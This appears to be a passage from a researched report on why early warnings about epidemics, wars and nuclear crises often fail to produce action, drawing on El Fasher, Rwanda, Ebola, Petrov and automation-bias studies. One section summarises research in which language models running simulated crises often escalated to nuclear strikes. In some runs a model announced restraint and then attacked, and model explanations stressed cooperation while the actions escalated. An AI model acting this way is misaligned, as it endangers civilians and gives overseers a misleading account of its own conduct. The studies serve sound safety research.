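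Statistical forecasts added little. VIEWS raised its forecast for Sudan sharply only after El Fasher had fallen. It also covers only state-based conflict, which excludes massacres of unarmed civilians. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counts those separately, as one-sided violence. Even a perfect forecast of battle deaths could therefore have missed most of the danger to the city's civilians.

The failure here was in the decision to act and, underlying that, in the means to do so. By August 2025 the probability of atrocities was so high that uncertainty can hardly explain the lack of action. Under the cost-loss rule, a risk of 80% would justify even a peacekeeping force that cost half as much as the disaster, provided it had a good chance of working. Governments doubted that they could get such a force into Darfur, or did not want to confront the RSF and its foreign backers.

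The officials who hesitated in 2024 had some justification. Thomas-Greenfield warned of an imminent massacre, but the city held out for another 18 months. Her warning would have counted as a false alarm if it had been treated as a three-month forecast. A force sent in the summer of 2024 would have had to stay for more than a year before the attack it was meant to prevent, unless its presence had deterred the RSF altogether.

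Rwanda is an older case. On 11 January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the commander of the UN peacekeepers there, cabled New York about an informant who trained militiamen. The informant had orders to register all Tutsi in the capital, Kigali, and believed the purpose was to exterminate them. Dallaire planned to seize the militia's hidden weapons within 36 hours. UN headquarters forbade the raid, citing the mission's mandate, and told him to inform Rwanda's president and three embassies instead. The genocide began in April and killed about 800,000 people, by the most common estimate. Two weeks into it, the Security Council voted to cut the force from about 2,500 troops to 270. The warning was not fully verified, since headquarters was unsure whether to trust the informant, but the main failure was the decision about how to respond.

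### Whether warning is the bottleneck

Many specialists in conflict prevention think better warnings would change little. In *Warning Without Response*, an essay from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, Monnier, Benett and colleagues argue that even robust early-warning systems rarely lead to timely political action. They blame weak political will, badly aligned incentives, unclear triggers for a response and a lack of capacity on the ground. Officials are also busy with existing crises and ask for more certainty before they spend money on possible ones. In *Preventing climate-change related conflict*, a policy brief from the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, Hirblinger (2026) argues that AI alone will not close the gap between warning and response.

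El Fasher and Rwanda strongly support this view. The Security Council had already heard everything important that a more accurate model could have shown about El Fasher. The Iran war supports the view in a different way, because the governments best placed to prevent the war chose to start it.

However, Monnier and colleagues weaken their own case somewhat by describing failures in the warnings themselves. They write that early-warning systems often become active only when a crisis is imminent, struggle to capture the causes of violence, and concentrate on about 40 fragile states. If an alert arrives after the cheap responses have stopped working, an official who ignores it may be making a reasonable decision. Statistical models also miss most new conflicts in places that have long been at peace, so officials may receive no warning of them at all.

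Ebola is the clearest counterexample. The DRC's government and WHO could not respond in March because neither knew about the epidemic, and both acted within days of learning which virus it was. Simulations by Mooring and colleagues can be used to compare the damage from late detection with the damage from a weak response. Assuming 200 deaths by 24 May instead of 50 has roughly the same effect as letting the virus spread unnoticed for three more weeks.

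| Deaths by 24 May | Share of patients isolated afterwards | Chance of at least 10,000 cases by 22 August |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | 6% |
| 200 | 70% | 42% |
| 50 | 20% | 85% |

In one model with uncertain inputs, three extra weeks of undetected spread make a very large epidemic about seven times as likely, and a weak response makes it about fourteen times as likely. These results suggest that late detection and the weak response both mattered, and that detecting the virus earlier would not have been enough. The epidemic kept growing for more than six months after it was widely known.

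Ebola and El Fasher differed more because one threat was hidden than because one was a health crisis and the other a conflict. An army besieging a city is in plain view, and the difficult part is getting anyone to stop it. A new outbreak is hard to spot where malaria is common, so detection can be the step that fails. Detection can also be the main obstacle in a conflict when the preparations are secret, and it can stop being the main obstacle during an epidemic, as it did in the DRC after 15 May.

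Hirblinger's recommendation that international partners support local warning systems in which communities take part fits the Ebola case well. Residents of Mongbwalu were reporting suspicious deaths by the end of April, and perhaps earlier. A local network that passed on such reports, together with a test for more than one species of Ebola virus, might have gained more time than better software for reading the news.

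Whether the gap between warning and action is closing remains an open question in the field. That question and the question of whom early-warning systems serve were main themes of a conference in Stockholm in June 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Turning Warnings into Action, and Action into Peace* (2026).

### Signals that came to nothing

These cases became famous because disaster followed, which makes them a biased sample. Researchers looked back at BEACON's reports from March and April because an epidemic broke out in May. Without it, the suspected case in Beni and the three patients in South Sudan would probably have been forgotten. Bhadelia and colleagues write that undiagnosed clusters are common in the region, and that the epidemic stood out only because its case count kept growing. Similarly, few people write histories of military build-ups that ended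 in a deal or besieged towns that fell without a massacre.

Two recent outbreaks show that warning and response can work, though a list of disasters would leave them out. In September 2025 the DRC declared an Ebola outbreak in Kasaï, which ended within three months after 64 cases. In 2026 Uganda took a sample from its first Bundibugyo patient on 11 May, confirmed the virus on 15 May and declared its outbreak over on 27 August, after 20 cases. Both responses had advantages that the one in Ituri lacked. Uganda knew from the start which virus it had, and Kasaï had less fighting than Ituri.

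This bias affects some conclusions more than others. Suppose health officials find 100 unexplained fever clusters and only one is the start of an epidemic. Sending samples from all of them for broader tests might cost $5,000 per cluster, or $500,000 in total. WHO and its partners are asking for $1.576 billion for six months of the response to the current epidemic. If early tests reduced that bill by even 1%, they would save nearly $16 million, so they would be worthwhile even though 99 of the 100 clusters did not become epidemics.

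Dallaire's cable and the walls around El Fasher make a strong case that sending troops, an expensive response, would have been justified in Rwanda and El Fasher. But these two cases cannot establish how often a government would be right if it sent troops after every similar warning, because that also depends on how many such warnings were not followed by disaster.

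## Studies of people and AI models choosing a response

Experiments can repeat the same crisis many times with different players, instructions or deadlines. A real event such as the siege of El Fasher can't be rerun with different advisers to see whether governments would have acted. The weakness of experiments is that nothing real is at stake.

### Language models in charge of a crisis

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had a language model run eight invented countries for 14 days. Each day, the countries chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear strikes. The researchers ran ten games with each of five models in each of three situations: a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

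All the models escalated early on, even after a calm start. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes made up 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions in the calm scenario, which was more than one strike per game on average because the eight countries took nearly 600 actions per game. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions.

*Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 14,400 simulations with 12 models in war and laboratory scenarios. Most of the models took the catastrophic action in 13% to 99% of runs. The scenarios offered no other way to reach the goal, so these figures measure how often a model will cause a catastrophe rather than fail at its task, not how often it would do so in a crisis with better options.

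*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the most elaborate games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

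At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, and twice a random accident built into the game turned a smaller escalation by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war.

Deadlines seemed to change how GPT-5.2 played. It was cautious and lost all four games against the other models when there was no deadline, but won six out of eight when there was one. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. The other models did not predict it. In one game, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted a conventional attack for the next turn, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign. Forecasts based on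 past behaviour failed here for much the same reason that conflict models miss new wars.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used single multiple-choice questions instead of long games. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the options were no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

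On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual policies. Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was an option had no clear effect on most of them, but raised the rate by up to 8 percentage points in others.

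The models also gave different answers to the same question, which an official who asked only once would not notice. All five answers agreed in only 43% of the escalation cases. In 24% of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others.

### Why the results differ so much

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models on a single decision in an invented board game. Each model advised a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. GPT-5.2 and three other models launched a strike in at least 83% of runs in every version of the game, including versions where their side was already winning.

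The language of the prompt affected some of the more hesitant models. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. With the English prompt, the rate rose to 93% when the model was told to reason only in English and was 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese. A safety test run only in English would miss this difference.

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which gave very different impressions of it.

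| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One choice in each of 76 crises | Less than 2% of answers |
| Payne | Long games without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Games with a deadline | Every game |
| Touchent | One choice against a defenceless opponent | 93% to 100% of runs |

The rates are not strictly comparable, because a game offers many chances to use a weapon and a single question offers only one. But the instructions probably explain much of the gap. Touchent told the model that its leaders expected it to win and that a launch would bring immediate victory, and did not mention civilians. A model that launches under those instructions is doing the task it was given. This is still worrying, because a real user might also describe a crisis as a contest to be won.

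These studies do not show whether newer models are more dangerous. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons in the 2024 study and their successors often did in 2026, but the two studies used different games. Researchers would have to run old and new models through the same game to find out, and companies have already replaced most of the models tested in 2026.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that models escalate because of the text they were trained on. Published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing a model's training text.

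In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the calm scenario from the 2024 study with a small model, Mistral-7B. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before each move reduced its average escalation score by 57%, and making its answers less random reduced the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

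Their result supports a weaker conclusion. The score measures only escalation, so a country that surrendered to every demand would get a very good score. If fewer than 50 extra words can make a model escalate much less, a careless or aggressive user can probably make it escalate more just as easily.

### Comparisons with human players

A high rate of escalation is hard to interpret without knowing what people would do in the same position. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared people with language models. Teams drawn from 214 national-security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and the models simulated the same teams. The game had no nuclear options.

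The models and the experts broadly agreed on strategy but differed on many individual actions, and the models were more aggressive than the experts in some versions. The results also depended on whether a model decided directly for the team or first wrote out a discussion among its members. In these discussions, the imaginary players agreed far too easily. Describing all the players as pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to the outcome. A government that used such a model to simulate a cabinet debate would therefore lose the chance to hear objections, which is the main benefit of having a debate.

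*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of students in four training exercises, on the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and an American wildfire. The models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of cases in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so choosing at random would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time.

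The drop in agreement between models and students in the second round may look larger than it is, because the wildfire exercise, where they agreed most, had no second round. Two groups of students might also disagree with each other quite often. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, so escalating as a game goes on is not unique to AI models. The models' explanations mostly stressed cooperation and stability, so someone who read only the explanations could miss how far the actions had escalated.

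Even a game with expert human players is a poor guide to how often something would happen in reality. In 2002 the American military spent $250 million on Millennium Challenge, a war game against an opponent resembling Iran. Paul Van Riper, the retired general playing the opponent, sank 16 American ships in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next.

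The game showed that a weaker opponent with decentralised command could keep fighting, and Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran* argues that it predicted the war of 2026. But in 2026 the United States and Israel struck first and destroyed most of Iran's navy before it could leave port, so the game's most famous event did not happen. War games are good at revealing possibilities planners have overlooked, but they don't measure how likely those possibilities are. Nuclear use in 95% of Payne's games therefore doesn't mean there is a 95% chance of nuclear use in a real crisis.

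### How people use a machine's advice

In all these studies, the model's choice was final, but in practice a model is more likely to advise an official, who then decides. Rivera and colleagues worry that officials will come to follow such advice with little thought. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that AI could give leaders false confidence in the information they receive, even if AI has no part in the launch decision. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own evidence contradicts it, give some idea of how serious these risks are.

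In a 1999 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, students using it missed the problem 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something that the instruments showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time.

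For early warning, the missed problems matter as much as the bad recommendations. A health officer who relies on software to rank news reports may stop looking for outbreaks the software has not flagged.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task also mattered, as did whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

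This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make officials worse at using it, by giving them confidence before they understand how it fails. But the study compared different people and did not train anyone. Its participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so military officers might behave differently.

Few experiments have studied health officials who receive outbreak alerts, and the closest evidence comes from doctors. A 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system.

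| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

People did better in a real government office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who take calls about possible child abuse see a computer-generated risk score. For a time, a software fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though overriding the system could require a supervisor's approval. The staff had other information, including what the caller had told them, while radiologists looking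 at an unclear image have much less to check a suggestion against.

### What makes people less likely to follow bad advice

In a later study, Skitka's team found that teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong recommendations, but no better at noticing problems the computer had missed. Two-person crews did no better than individuals, so adding a second officer provides little protection if both are looking at the same screen. Holding people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions did reduce errors.

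Stating a forecast's uncertainty also helps people make decisions. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked students to decide whether to salt roads against ice. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only a predicted temperature, and they lost less trust when a forecast turned out to be wrong. This supports publishing probabilities in conflict warnings, as long as the probabilities are well calibrated.

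Another method is to have people decide before they see the AI's advice. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded their own answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. The drawback is that people may also reject more correct advice. If an AI system gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 90 are right, people have 90 correct recommendations they could mistakenly reject and only 10 errors to catch.

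| | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer sees the advice first | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Officer decides first | 9 | 4 | 13 |

Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation leads to more mistakes overall but fewer cases of following bad advice. In this example it is worthwhile only if following a wrong recommendation does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is easily true of a missile launch, but probably not of sending a laboratory team to a suspected outbreak, because failing to send a team when one is needed is the more serious mistake.

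### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the command centre near Moscow, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported that it was a false alarm. The warning system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as the glare of rocket engines.

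The satellite system could only check whether the light looked like a launch. Petrov knew that an American first strike would probably involve hundreds of missiles, because five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He also knew that the system was new and unreliable, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much this knowledge mattered. Suppose the chance of an American attack on a given night was 1 in 10,000, and the system gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000. An alarm would then mean about a 9% chance of a real attack. Now suppose that only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with five missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few. The chance that a five-missile alarm was real would then be about 0.2%. Petrov was less confident than this, and told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been certain the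 alarm was false.

The episode is only one case, so it cannot prove that a human should make such decisions, although it is often cited as proof. An officer who is right only 5% of the time still has a 5% chance of being right in a single case. An officer who dismissed every alarm would also have been right that night, but disastrously wrong in a real attack. Petrov thought the outcome might have been different with another officer on duty, because he had a civilian education and the others were professional soldiers trained to obey orders. His job was to report an attack, and others would have decided whether to retaliate, so nobody knows how close the false alarm came to starting a war.

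### Having minutes and having weeks

A person who has only minutes to decide can rarely collect new evidence. If the only information comes from the machine, asking for human approval adds little, since the cockpit and mammogram studies suggest that people will often accept a wrong recommendation. Petrov had radar as a second source and a good idea of what a real attack would look like. An organisation that expects decisions within minutes therefore has to prepare beforehand by training staff on the system's known failures, connecting an independent sensor and settling what to do if the system and the sensor disagree. Payne's games also give reason to be cautious about telling a model that time is running out.

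A person with weeks to decide can write down an estimate before looking at the model's, telephone people in the region and ask colleagues to argue the opposite case. They can also test the model by changing the language, the country or the stated goal, or by repeating the same question. If a model recommends a dangerous option 30% of the time, one answer will probably not reveal it, but five answers have an 83% chance of doing so. Repeating a question takes only seconds, so someone with minutes could do it too, but they would have little time to work out why the answers differ. Consistent advice can still be dangerous. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent advice on escalation and also recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model.

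## Who decides now, and responses fixed in advance

Treaties and national laws give particular officials and councils the authority to act on warnings about disease, war and nuclear weapons, whether they have minutes or weeks to respond. The main exception is pre-agreed triggers, where people make most of the decision months or years before the crisis.

### Disease

The International Health Regulations bind nearly every state. Each government assesses events on its own territory against the same four criteria that Germany's public health institute uses to select signals. If an event meets any two of them, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. The Regulations also set a fixed trigger, which requires notification of even a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new subtype of human flu, whether or not it meets the criteria. The 24 hours start once the government has assessed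 the event, so a slow assessment delays the reporting deadline.

WHO can also use other sources, such as news articles found by EIOS. Before acting on such a report, WHO must ask the government concerned to verify it, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the government then refuses WHO's offer of help and the danger is great enough, WHO should tell other states what it knows. An article flagged by software can therefore lead to an inquiry within hours, but under the Regulations it cannot trigger a response by itself.

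Only WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern. The event must be extraordinary, put other states at risk through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated response. The International Health Regulations set no minimum number of cases or deaths. The Director-General consults the affected states and an Emergency Committee of outside experts, whose advice is not binding. In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although more committee members opposed the declaration than supported it.

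The declaration lets WHO publish information that governments had shared in confidence, and issue temporary recommendations, which expire after three months unless WHO extends them. The recommendations are not binding, and the declaration does not oblige any country to close a border or send aid.

Amendments in force since 19 September 2025 added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". To declare one, the Director-General must find that a communicable disease meets four further conditions:

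- It has spread widely to several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is overwhelming their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It needs rapid international action that involves the whole of government and society.

Governments rejected a proposal for an "early action alert", a lower level for events that fall short of an emergency. It would have suited the doubtful early signals that surveillance software mostly produces. The amendments also require each country to name an authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations, and create a committee of member states that helps with implementation but cannot punish anyone. Eleven states, including the United States, Germany and Brazil, initially rejected the amendments, seven of them because their parliaments had to approve first.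 The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024), the resolution that adopted the amendments, also asks the Director-General to develop the risk-assessment approach behind emergency declarations. A model could one day contribute to that assessment, but the Director-General would still decide whether to declare an emergency.

The Ebola declaration of 17 May 2026 shows how much the procedure leaves to judgement. WHO had confirmed only eight cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and two in Uganda, but Tedros gave more weight to signs of a much larger outbreak. Most of the first samples were positive, clusters of deaths were appearing across Ituri, and the two patients in Uganda's capital had no apparent link to each other. WHO's statement at first also listed a confirmed case in Kinshasa, which WHO removed the same day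 after a second test came back negative. The error didn't undermine the decision, since the Ugandan cases were enough to show international spread.

Tedros was the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening the committee, according to remarks published by WHO (2026). The Regulations allow this if the affected states agree, and he had consulted the health ministers of the DRC and Uganda. If a government disagrees and 48 hours of consultation do not settle the matter, the committee has to meet first, so the two countries saved time by cooperating. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that the committee met on 19 May and agreed that the epidemic was an emergency but not a pandemic emergency. By 20 May Tedros had approved $3.9 million from WHO's emergency fund, and Uganda's president had postponed the annual Martyrs' Day celebrations, which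 can draw two million people, a national decision that no WHO official could have ordered.

### Armed conflict

Under the UN Charter, the Security Council decides whether a situation threatens international peace and whether to respond with sanctions or force. Its decisions bind all UN members. They need nine of 15 votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. The Secretary-General may bring a danger to the Council's attention but cannot make it act. In November 2024, while the Rapid Support Forces were besieging El Fasher, Russia vetoed a resolution on protecting civilians in Sudan that the other 14 members had voted for.

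The African Union's 2002 protocol creating its Peace and Security Council also set up the Continental Early Warning System, which has a situation room in Addis Ababa that collects reports from the regions. The chair of the African Union's Commission uses these reports to advise the Council, which has 15 members and no veto. In cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, the heads of state can authorise an intervention without the country's consent. In December 2015 the Council authorised a force of 5,000 for Burundi and threatened to send it even if Burundi refused, but a month later the heads of state declined to send it without Burundi's agreement.

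National governments supply the troops and most of the money, and their laws on sending troops abroad differ. Germany's government needs parliament's approval before it sends armed forces into a foreign conflict. An American president can act first, but a 1973 law requires a report to Congress within 48 hours and withdrawal after 60 days unless Congress agrees. Presidents have often disputed that law's limits. None of these procedures gives a forecast any legal effect, so a ministry has no more duty to act on a 66% chance of war than on a 6% chance.

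Even NATO's mutual-defence treaty does not fix the response in advance. Under Article 5, an armed attack on one ally counts as an attack on all, but each ally then takes the action it considers necessary, which need not be military.

### Nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Five weeks later Biden signed the annual defence act, in which Congress declared as US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear orders. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command. These texts, and an older British and French commitment, differ in how much of the process from warning to launch they cover.

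| Text | What people must control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese affirmation, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None; a political commitment |
| British and French policy | All actions critical to informing and carrying out the decision | None; a political commitment |
| US defence act for 2025 | Carrying out the president's decision | A statute, but this part is a statement of policy with no penalty |
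| General Assembly resolution 80/23 | Command, control and communications systems | None; a recommendation |

The differences would matter in a case like Stanislav Petrov's. Suppose software alone judged whether a satellite had detected a real launch, and a president then had ten minutes to respond. The American and Chinese wording would allow this, because a person would still make the decision. It would be hard to reconcile with the British and French wording, because judging whether the attack is real is critical to informing the decision.

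In the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), members "demanded" human control, but the Assembly cannot bind states to it. They also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which AI systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted against the resolution a year after affirming much the same principle with China. France had voted against the text in committee, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor,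 Vol. 23, No. 6*, despite its own policy of human control. These governments apparently accept the principle but do not want the Assembly to supervise it.

The subject returned to the Assembly's agenda in autumn 2026. India told delegates on 19 October that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). On 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control at a conference. The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it. No treaty in force obliges a nuclear-armed state to keep a person in the decision. National policy keeps people there, but a government can change it, and outsiders cannot inspect the software.

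### How a pre-agreed trigger works

Aid agencies use triggers in anticipatory action, which means paying for help before a predicted disaster strikes. The designers of a scheme agree in advance on a forecast, a threshold, a sum of money, and the activities that the money will pay for.

In 2020 the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund set aside about $5.2 million for floods on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh. UN agencies were to begin preparing when a global flood model gave more than a 50% chance of a severe, one-in-five-year flood about ten days ahead. They were to start handing out help when a shorter-range forecast from Bangladesh's own flood centre confirmed the danger about five days ahead. The global forecast met the first threshold on 4 July. The World Food Programme then sent about $53 each to 23,434 households, most of it before the flood peaked. Other UN agencies supplied animal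 feed, storage drums and hygiene kits.

Ashley Pople and colleagues later compared households that had received the cash with similar ones that had not. Those with the cash were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood, and they were still eating somewhat better three months later. This is good evidence that the money helped, but weaker evidence for paying early, because the comparison households received no cash, rather than the same amount after the flood.

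A trigger can also fail because of a hidden assumption. Malawi bought drought insurance for the 2015–16 season from African Risk Capacity, an insurer that the African Union helped to set up. The insurer's model used rainfall and the water needs of maize to estimate how many people a drought would affect. Its estimate was about 21,000, too few for a payment, while the government counted more than 6 million people in need of food. An investigation found that the model assumed a slow-growing type of maize, although many farmers had switched to a faster-growing type that needed rain at different times. The insurer corrected the assumption and paid $8.1 million in January 2017, about nine months after Malawi had declared a disaster.

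### Why conflict has few triggers

Floods and droughts recur often enough for designers to test a threshold. A once-in-five-years flood should appear about six times in 30 years of records for one river. A country long at peace, with a 0.5% monthly risk of conflict, would have an outbreak about once in 17 years, so its own history has too few cases to show whether a threshold works. Data from other countries may not apply.

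Unlike a river, people at war might also change their behavior because of the trigger. If 25 deaths in a month automatically brought sanctions on a government, its opponents would have a reason to stage an attack, and the government would have a reason to hide the bodies. If the same death toll released aid to a district, an armed group might try to seize the aid. A conflict trigger would also have to rely on casualty reports, which the warring parties already manipulate, whereas flood schemes can use gauges and satellites.

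The responses also differ. A false flood alarm gives poor families an extra $53 and does little harm. After a false alarm about war, sending mediators could embarrass a country's government, and sanctions or troops could start the crisis they were meant to prevent. Even when a war is coming, the right response depends on who is about to attack whom and why, which no one can build into a threshold set years earlier.

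Aid for civilians is easier to arrange in advance than pressure on the parties to a conflict. The Start Fund, run by a network of charities, pays for help before expected crises, including violence around elections. Charities raise each alert and a committee of members decides whether to fund it, so payment is fast but not automatic. A trigger could reasonably release money automatically for activities that are useful whether or not war breaks out, such as stocking a clinic or renewing a contract for satellite images. The cost-loss rule justifies such cheap measures even when war is unlikely.

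Political leaders who announce a trigger for force may also change their minds once it is met. In August 2012 Barack Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a "red line". A year later the Syrian government killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus. Obama asked Congress to approve strikes, then accepted a Russian proposal to remove the weapons instead. That may have been a better outcome than the strikes, but it shows that a leader who announces a trigger without a binding commitment still has to decide what to do when it is met.

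### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank tried an automatic trigger for epidemic aid in 2017. Its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility sold $320 million in bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through related contracts. Bondholders received interest of 6.5 or 11.1 percentage points above a benchmark rate, depending on the risk they took. If a severe epidemic met preset conditions, they would lose some or all of their money, and the Bank would give it to poor countries.

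A payment for a coronavirus required all of these conditions:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the start of the outbreak.
- At least 250 people had died in the countries covered.
- At least 20 of the deaths were in a second country.
- The number of cases in those countries was still growing fast enough.

WHO declared Covid-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The bonds' conditions were not met until 31 March, and the firm that did the calculation confirmed this on 17 April. On 27 April, 88 days after WHO's declaration, the facility allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. This was the most it could pay for a coronavirus. By then the world had about 3 million confirmed cases.

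The 12-week wait gave investors reliable figures, but it meant the money would come too late to stop an outbreak early. If cases double every week, 12 weeks of unchecked growth multiply them by about 4,000. The bonds also paid nothing for the DRC's Ebola epidemic of 2018–20, which killed more than 2,200 people, because only a handful of the deaths were in Uganda, too few to meet the condition on a second country. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the bonds' design made them bound to fail in an Ebola epidemic. A separate pool of cash, which the facility's managers could release at their discretion, paid tens of millions of dollars towards the Ebola response.

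Under their 2017 terms, the bonds would probably have released no money for the 2026 Ebola epidemic either, even though it caused more than 20 times the required number of deaths. By 11 November, WHO had reported 5,471 confirmed deaths in the DRC, but no more than three in either Uganda or Kenya, even counting probable ones. The bonds matured in July 2020 and the Bank did not replace them.

### Twenty-one days without a new case

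Officials can also set triggers for ending a response. Ebola takes up to 21 days to cause symptoms, so if nobody in a health zone has fallen ill for that long, every chain of infection there may have ended. During the 2026 epidemic, WHO counted a zone as active if it had reported a confirmed case in the past 21 days. Officials wait twice as long, until 42 days after the last possible exposure to a confirmed case, before declaring a whole outbreak over. They may be tempted to move staff elsewhere once a zone has gone 21 days without a case.

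*Renewed Confirmed-Case Reporting in Health Zones* (2026), an August preprint, examined whether cases returned in DRC health zones that had gone 21 days without a new confirmed case. Of 51 affected zones, 17 had reached that point by 2 August, and ten of them then reported a new case 2 to 42 days later. With so few zones, the true rate of recurrence could be anywhere from 33% to 82%. Two of the seven zones without a recurrence had been observed for only one day beyond the 21, so the final count may be higher.

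| Days after completing the 21-day interval | Estimated chance of a new case by then |
|---|---|
| 7 | 20% |
| 14 | 41% |
| 21 | 49% |
| 28 | 56% |

A longer wait would have avoided many premature withdrawals, but not all. The table implies that a zone with no case for 42 days still had about a 14% chance of reporting one in the following week. That figure is rough because it rests on a single recurrence.

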